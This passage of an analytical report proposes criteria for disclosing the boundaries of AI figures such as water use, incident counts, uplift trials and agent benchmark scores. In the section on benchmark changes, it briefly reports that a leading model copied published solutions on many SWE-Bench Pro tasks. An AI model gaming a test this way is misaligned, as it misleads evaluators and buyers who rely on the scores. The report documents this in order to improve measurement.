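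|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14044 | Yes, with reasons | When comparing products | Functional unit | Data and assumptions | In some cases |
| GHG Protocol, Scope 2 | Yes | Base year only | No | Calculation methods | Location and market totals |
| AI emissions framework | Fixed list | No | Million tokens | Model and region | Location and market totals |
| STREAM | Omitted questions | Yes, or a reason and another comparison | Questions and runs | Yes | Yes, or a statement that none exists |
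| EU code of practice | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Enough to reproduce the test | No specific rule |
| International Network guidance | Yes | Consider one | No specific rule | Procedure and changes | Effect of changes |
| CONSORT | Participants, with reasons | Comparison group | People analysed | What each group received | Difference and ratio |
| OECD incident framework | No | No | No | Some system details | No |

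The alternative results in the table rarely use a different system boundary. The two Scope 2 totals cover the same electricity and differ only in the emission rate. None of the environmental standards would have required Google to publish a second water figure that included power plants, unless Google had chosen to do a life-cycle assessment and the sensitivity rules had applied.

Incident counts have the weakest disclosure rules. A publisher can report a rise in incidents without estimating exposure or explaining when it merges several reports into one. Existing standards cover uplift trials better, because CONSORT already includes most of what readers need. But CONSORT was designed for medicine and has no items for a model's safeguards or scaffold, so a developer could combine it with STREAM's criteria on configuration.

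### Do companies comply, and does it help?

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria scored, but none met the other seven. No report gave an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete results that would have disproved its conclusions.

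Individual evaluations met fewer criteria than the combined total suggests. The best-reported test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while Gemini's best met 5 of 19. The three companies were already among the most open, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. The reports came out before STREAM, so the scores are a baseline and don't measure the standard's effect.

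OpenAI's choice of test format hid an improvement from o1 to the newer o3. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, but not that this differed from the recommended format, which appeared only after its report.

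*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a finding from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index that developers disclose no meaningful environmental information for the vast majority of leading models. The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. But Stanford's researchers changed the indicators and added companies between the two editions, so the fall doesn't measure how much any one company's openness declined.

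The best evidence that reporting rules work comes from medicine. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting guideline had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how often researchers adequately explained how they had kept recruiters from knowing which group the next participant would join. They did so in 45% of trials in endorsing journals, compared with 22% elsewhere.

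Better journals may have been more likely to endorse CONSORT, and few of the evaluations adjusted for this. Even if endorsement caused all of the improvement, more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still left out the information. Editors can refuse to publish an incomplete paper, but an AI company usually publishes its own report, so a voluntary checklist may have less effect unless a regulator, customer or outside reviewer checks that the company followed it.

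## Criteria for disclosing a boundary

Few existing standards require a publisher to show how a result would change under another boundary. The nine criteria below are a proposal for closing that gap. They apply to any published figure about AI, and a reader can run most of the tests without the publisher's data.

| Criterion | Test for a reader |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the question or decision the figure is for | Would the answer change if the figure doubled? |
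| 2. List what the figure includes and any material exclusions, with reasons | Could a stranger tell whether a backup generator or a near miss counts? |
| 3. State the unit of count and the denominator | Is it clear what one item is, and whether multiplying gives a total? |
| 4. State the baseline | Is it clear what the comparison group could use? |
| 5. State the configuration and date | Could another team repeat the measurement? |
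| 6. Apply one inclusion principle throughout, or explain the exception | Does an item count in one metric but not in the next, for no stated reason? |
| 7. Give the result under at least one wider or narrower boundary | Does the second result deal with the largest or most disputed exclusion? |
| 8. Compare figures only after converting them to a common boundary | Does every "times lower" name the boundary that both figures share? |
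| 9. Log changes of boundary and recalculate earlier values | Does at least one value appear under both the old rule and the new one? |

### Purpose, contents and unit

A figure needs a stated purpose because no boundary suits every question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that regulators and designers don't currently use uplift studies for "go/no-go" decisions, so the studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for a single effect. But a company with a risk threshold does face a yes-or-no decision, which requires a success rate and a confidence interval.

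An exclusion is material if including the item could change the answer to the stated question. Water used at power plants is material to a national total but not to a town sizing its pipes. Publishers should give their reason for an exclusion because readers will respond differently to a lack of data, which better measurement can fix, than to a claim that the item isn't the publisher's responsibility, which people have to argue about.

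The unit and denominator matter most for incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues note that a raw count mixes how readily people report harm, how widely they use the system, and how often each use causes harm. Without a denominator, nobody can separate the last two. If the denominator is unknown, the publisher should write "unknown". Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. They couldn't classify the trend in AI cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They also note that attackers don't declare their activity and that failed attacks go unreported.

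### Baseline, configuration and date

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological test results only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. This comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

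For misuse, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends publishing scores for people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. The AI-alone score is worth including because an agent sometimes does better than the people using the same model.

Researchers often leave out even basic configuration details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the papers read in full gave the evaluation date. Among full papers on reasoning models, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The audit proposes a 13-item reporting checklist.

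Researchers dispute how much the scaffold matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that it often matters more than the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference about twice the spread among the six models.

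*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which five scaffolds differed by only 4.9 points and twelve models by 16.8. In its own tests on hard tasks, no scaffold was consistently best. It also notes that most such comparisons rest on single runs, so nobody knows how much of the difference is variation between runs of the same scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that the effect of the scaffold varies by benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that different scaffolds rank the models consistently, one benchmark scored 0.85 and another 0.15. Since nobody can predict the size of the effect, publishers should name the scaffold and state whether the score describes the model or the whole system.

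### Consistent rules and a second result

Readers can easily miss an inconsistent rule when each metric follows its own convention. Google counted power plants in its carbon figure but not in its water figure, and a sentence explaining the exception would have alerted readers. Comparisons with competitors also need a consistent rule. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. If a company carefully connected its own product and gave its rivals the minimal version, the comparison would measure the effort it put into each connection.

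A second result, calculated with a different boundary, shows whether an exclusion matters. Google published one alongside its water figure of 0.26 mL, but with a narrower boundary. Elsworth and colleagues give this second result as 0.12 mL in a table and 0.15 mL in the text, and their inputs support 0.12 mL. Either number makes 0.26 mL look comprehensive, whereas a result that included power plants, about 1.0 mL, would have shown readers what was missing. The test is therefore whether the second result adds back the largest or most disputed exclusion.

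A second result can also reverse a ranking. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on a revised set of 642 software tasks. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9% and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 solved 93.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, Gemini solved 58.8% and Sonnet 88.2%. The two models ran in different scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap on the harder tasks, but a buyer with difficult work would still want to see both results.

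### Comparisons and changes over time

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that differences in set-up and model access make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison. Evaluators can run every model in one scaffold, which gives a ranking that holds only for that scaffold, or they can run several models in several scaffolds and report how much the models and the scaffolds each contribute. If figures can't be converted to a common basis, as with Mistral's 45 mL of water, which isn't broken down, publishers can list them separately but shouldn't calculate a ratio between them.

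SWE-Bench Pro shows why changes to a benchmark should be logged. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI then audited the benchmark for flaws. Dan and colleagues later repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. They also cut off agents' internet access, because one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site it copied from, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

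Readers can calculate the maximum effect of some changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solves 400 of them scores 82.6%, and its score on all 500 would be between 80.0% and 83.2%. Epoch AI also upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, but readers can't calculate the effect of that upgrade this way.

A publisher that changes its scoring rules should run at least one old model under the new ones. Suppose an old model scored 60% under the old rules and 75% under the new ones, and a newer model scores 80% under the new rules. Without the rerun, the newer model would appear 20 points better, but the gap under the same rules is 5 points. If a rerun is impossible, the publisher should mark a break in the series.

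### Four model disclosures

A disclosure for Google's water figure could read:

> The median Gemini text prompt consumed 0.26 mL of cooling water in May 2025. This figure describes a typical prompt and can't be multiplied to give a total. It is the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. It covers water consumed at Google's data centres and leaves out power plants, hardware manufacturing and training. Adding power plants at a US average rate gives about 1.0 mL. Our carbon figure does include power plants and hardware, and we have not stated the reason for the difference. The water figure has no baseline. Comparable estimates for GPT-3 are 2.2 mL on site and 16.9 mL with power plants. The mean, the length of the median prompt and where prompts run are unknown outside Google.

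This would have prevented the conclusion that a Gemini prompt uses nearly 200 times less water than a GPT-3 request. When both figures use the same boundary, the ratio is about 8.5 or 17.

For the AI Incident Database's annual count:

> **We recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.** These figures count the events our editors accepted and don't measure how dangerous AI is. One incident is one event in which AI allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, however many articles covered it. We normally leave out forecasts, ordinary outages and errors that occur only in testing, and we miss harms that nobody reports. The denominator is unknown. The counts are those in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and late reports may raise both. The OECD's monitor, which has broader rules and uses software to screen news, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

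Without this disclosure, a reader could conclude that AI became 55% more dangerous in a year. In the self-harm case that Mengesha and colleagues studied, the number of matching entries in this database rose sixfold while the estimated share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell by nearly half.

For the largest laboratory trial of novices:

> **Of the novices in the trial, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it completed three core laboratory tasks.** The trial tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work within eight weeks. Of 153 participants, 77 had AI and the internet and 76 had only the internet, though 4 of the 76 reported occasional AI use. The AI group used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as available from June to August 2025, without safety classifiers. The difference in completion rates was −1.4 percentage points (about −10 to +7), and the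 ratio was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). The tasks leave out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A pooled estimate for a typical task, an analysis we chose after seeing the results, gives a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). We don't know how newer models or more time would affect the results.

The disclosure would stop readers from concluding that AI gives novices no help, or from quoting the 1.42 as proof that it does. Hong and colleagues found that leaving out the four people who had used AI changed none of their conclusions. That result is worth publishing because AI use in the comparison group could hide an effect.

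For an agent benchmark:

> **Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% (98.4 to 99.8) of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2.** This score describes the model and scaffold together, at the "xhigh" effort setting, as published in October 2026. A task counts as solved if the agent's code passes hidden tests in a clean copy of the software. The agent had no internet access except to reach its own model. We removed 89 of the original 731 tasks, mostly because of faults in the tests or grading, and repaired 391. The score on the 51 hard tasks was 98.0%. The baseline is ten other AI systems. These scores aren't comparable with scores on the original tasks. We don't know how much of the code a human reviewer would accept.

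The tasks and the rules both changed between the earlier 80.3% figure and the 99.4% figure, so the difference does not show that agents improved by 19 points.

### Commercial secrets and hazardous details

Most of the information in a boundary disclosure is of no use to a competitor. Google could state that its water figure leaves out power plants without revealing anything about its chips. Quantities such as hardware utilization and the energy each model uses are harder to disclose, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* accepts that providers have legitimate reasons to protect them.

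A company can publish a ratio without revealing the sensitive totals. Training emissions of 0.1 kg per million tokens could mean 10,000 tonnes spread over 100 trillion tokens, or 1,000 tonnes spread over 10 trillion. But outsiders can't check the ratio. In the framework's example, training accounts for 5% to 83% of a customer's emissions, depending on how many tokens the model is assumed to process in its lifetime. An auditor bound by confidentiality could verify the ratio. If a company still refuses to publish an item, it should write "withheld" so that readers know the omission is deliberate.

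Misuse studies have a stronger reason for secrecy, because the details could help an attacker. When details are withheld, McCaslin and colleagues recommend a statement from an independent reviewer, which would work for boundaries too. The statement should name the reviewer, list what they saw, and state whether anything withheld would change the result or its boundary. The public version of the study can usually still include the baseline, number of participants, time limit and confidence interval.

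A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewer may choose a lenient one, so a government institute is better. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that developers run their most important human studies with these institutes. A reviewer who joins at the start can also check that the developer didn't change the baseline after seeing the results.

### Cost to small groups

A team already has most of the facts needed to meet the first six criteria. Writing down the date of a test takes only a few words, so effort can't explain why more than four-fifths of the papers in the *Frontier Lag* audit left it out. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for their much more detailed standard.

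A second result sometimes takes little work too. For example, adding power plants' water use to Google's water figure takes one multiplication. Repairing and recalculating a benchmark takes far more work. Dan and colleagues needed 23 engineers and 404 hours just to judge flagged tasks, and they also had to run the models again. A small group could meet the criteria by marking earlier values as "not recalculated" and giving a rough range for the alternative boundary. The fuller requirements should apply to large companies and to figures that governments use in decisions.

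### Boundary shopping

A publisher can fully disclose its boundary and still have chosen the most flattering one. Suppose a footprint depends on four choices, each with a defensible option that lowers the result by 20%. A publisher that takes all four lower options reports 41% of the highest figure (0.8⁴) without saying anything false. If it also reported the result with one choice reversed, that second figure would be 51% of the highest, and readers would still greatly underestimate the range.

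If several choices favour the publisher, the second result should reverse all of them. It also helps to fix the boundary before seeing the data, as Hong and colleagues did by registering their main outcome in advance. Annual figures should keep last year's boundary by default. These rules can't prevent publishers from choosing the boundary that gives the result they want, but they make it easier for critics to find such choices and measure their effect.

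### Where indirect effects should stop

Indirect effects often shrink along a supply chain, so a study can count most of them even if the chain never ends. A data centre needs servers, the server factory needs machines, and the machine maker needs steel. Suppose making a server emits 100 kg at the factory, 50 kg at its suppliers, 25 kg at their suppliers, and so on. The total approaches 200 kg as more stages are added. A study that stops at the factory misses half of that, while one that covers four stages misses about 6%.

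This loss is called cut-off or truncation error. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, found that it varies by product but can be on the order of 50% in conventional studies, which trace individual processes. A cut-off rule applied to each item separately can also mislead. If a hundred suppliers each contribute 0.5% of a total, a rule that excludes anything below 1% leaves out half of the total. Publishers should therefore estimate the combined size of everything they exclude.

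Analysts can fill the gap with input-output data, which estimates emissions from the money flowing between sectors. This method covers the whole supply chain but treats every product in a sector alike, which causes aggregation error. Yang and colleagues argued in 2017 that combining the two methods isn't necessarily more accurate than tracing processes alone. *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results* replied that, with realistic data, truncation error is larger than aggregation error.

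For AI, aggregation error can be severe, because spending-based factors put AI in the same sector as cheap web hosting. As a sensible compromise, publishers can use physical data for the main sources and sector averages only for the remainder, which they should show separately. They can stop the analysis when anything left out couldn't change the decision. This rule fails for changes in behaviour, such as people using AI more as it gets cheaper, because these effects may not shrink at each step. Publishers should list these effects as excluded unless they have evidence of their size.

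### Double counting across reporters

Wider boundaries make different companies' figures overlap. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 frequently asked questions* explains that Scope 3 categories don't overlap within one company's report, but the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Myth busting* notes that different companies "duplicatively" report the same emissions in Scope 3, so adding up many companies' Scope 3 emissions and comparing the total with their combined Scope 1 emissions exaggerates the supply chain's share. A single year's Scope 3 total can also include emissions from past and future years.

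Overlapping figures can each be correct. An AI company and the utility that supplies it can both count a power plant's water, because each figure describes what that firm depends on. Adding the two figures counts the same water twice, so a disclosure should state whether its figure can be summed with others. A national total should count each litre once, where it evaporates. For incidents, a shared identifier would let authorities match two companies' reports of the same death.

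### Readers who ignore caveats

Evidence from health news suggests that caveats have a limited effect. Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases, described in *Claims of causality in health news*. They suggested headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence, explicit caveats about cause and effect, both, or no changes. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Caveats about causality in medical studies linked to more accurate news coverage* reports that 56% of news headlines matched the evidence when the researchers had suggested better headlines and claims, compared with 52% for unchanged releases. The effect was larger when analysed by the changes press offices actually made.

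Specialists make mistakes too. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* states that Google cut the electricity used per prompt 47-fold in a year. Elsworth and colleagues gave that figure for emissions from electricity, while electricity use per prompt fell 33-fold.

Publishers should put the boundary in the name of the figure. "0.26 mL of cooling water" is harder to misquote than "0.26 mL of water" with the boundary given in a note. The *Frontier Lag* audit found that only 2.2% of abstracts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, about a tenth of the share for full papers, so people who read only the abstract would usually miss this information even when the paper includes it.

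The longer disclosure is useful even if only a few people read it. Ren and de Vries-Gao could tell that Google's water figure left out the water used by power plants because Google had defined the metric, and anyone can estimate the missing amount because Google also published its energy figure.

### If a publisher can meet only three

The list of exclusions and the second result should take priority for every kind of figure. Outsiders need the exclusions to convert a figure to another boundary, and most readers need a second result to know whether the conversion matters. Publishers are also best placed to supply both, whereas readers can often judge for themselves whether a figure suits their question or whether its rules are consistent.

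The third choice depends on the figure. For footprints and incident counts, it should be the unit and denominator, because readers are likely to multiply the number or treat it as a risk. For an uplift trial, it should be the baseline, since the result has no meaning without one. For a benchmark, it should be the configuration and date, including the task set version. With these three items, each of the four model disclosures would still prevent the mistaken conclusion described above.
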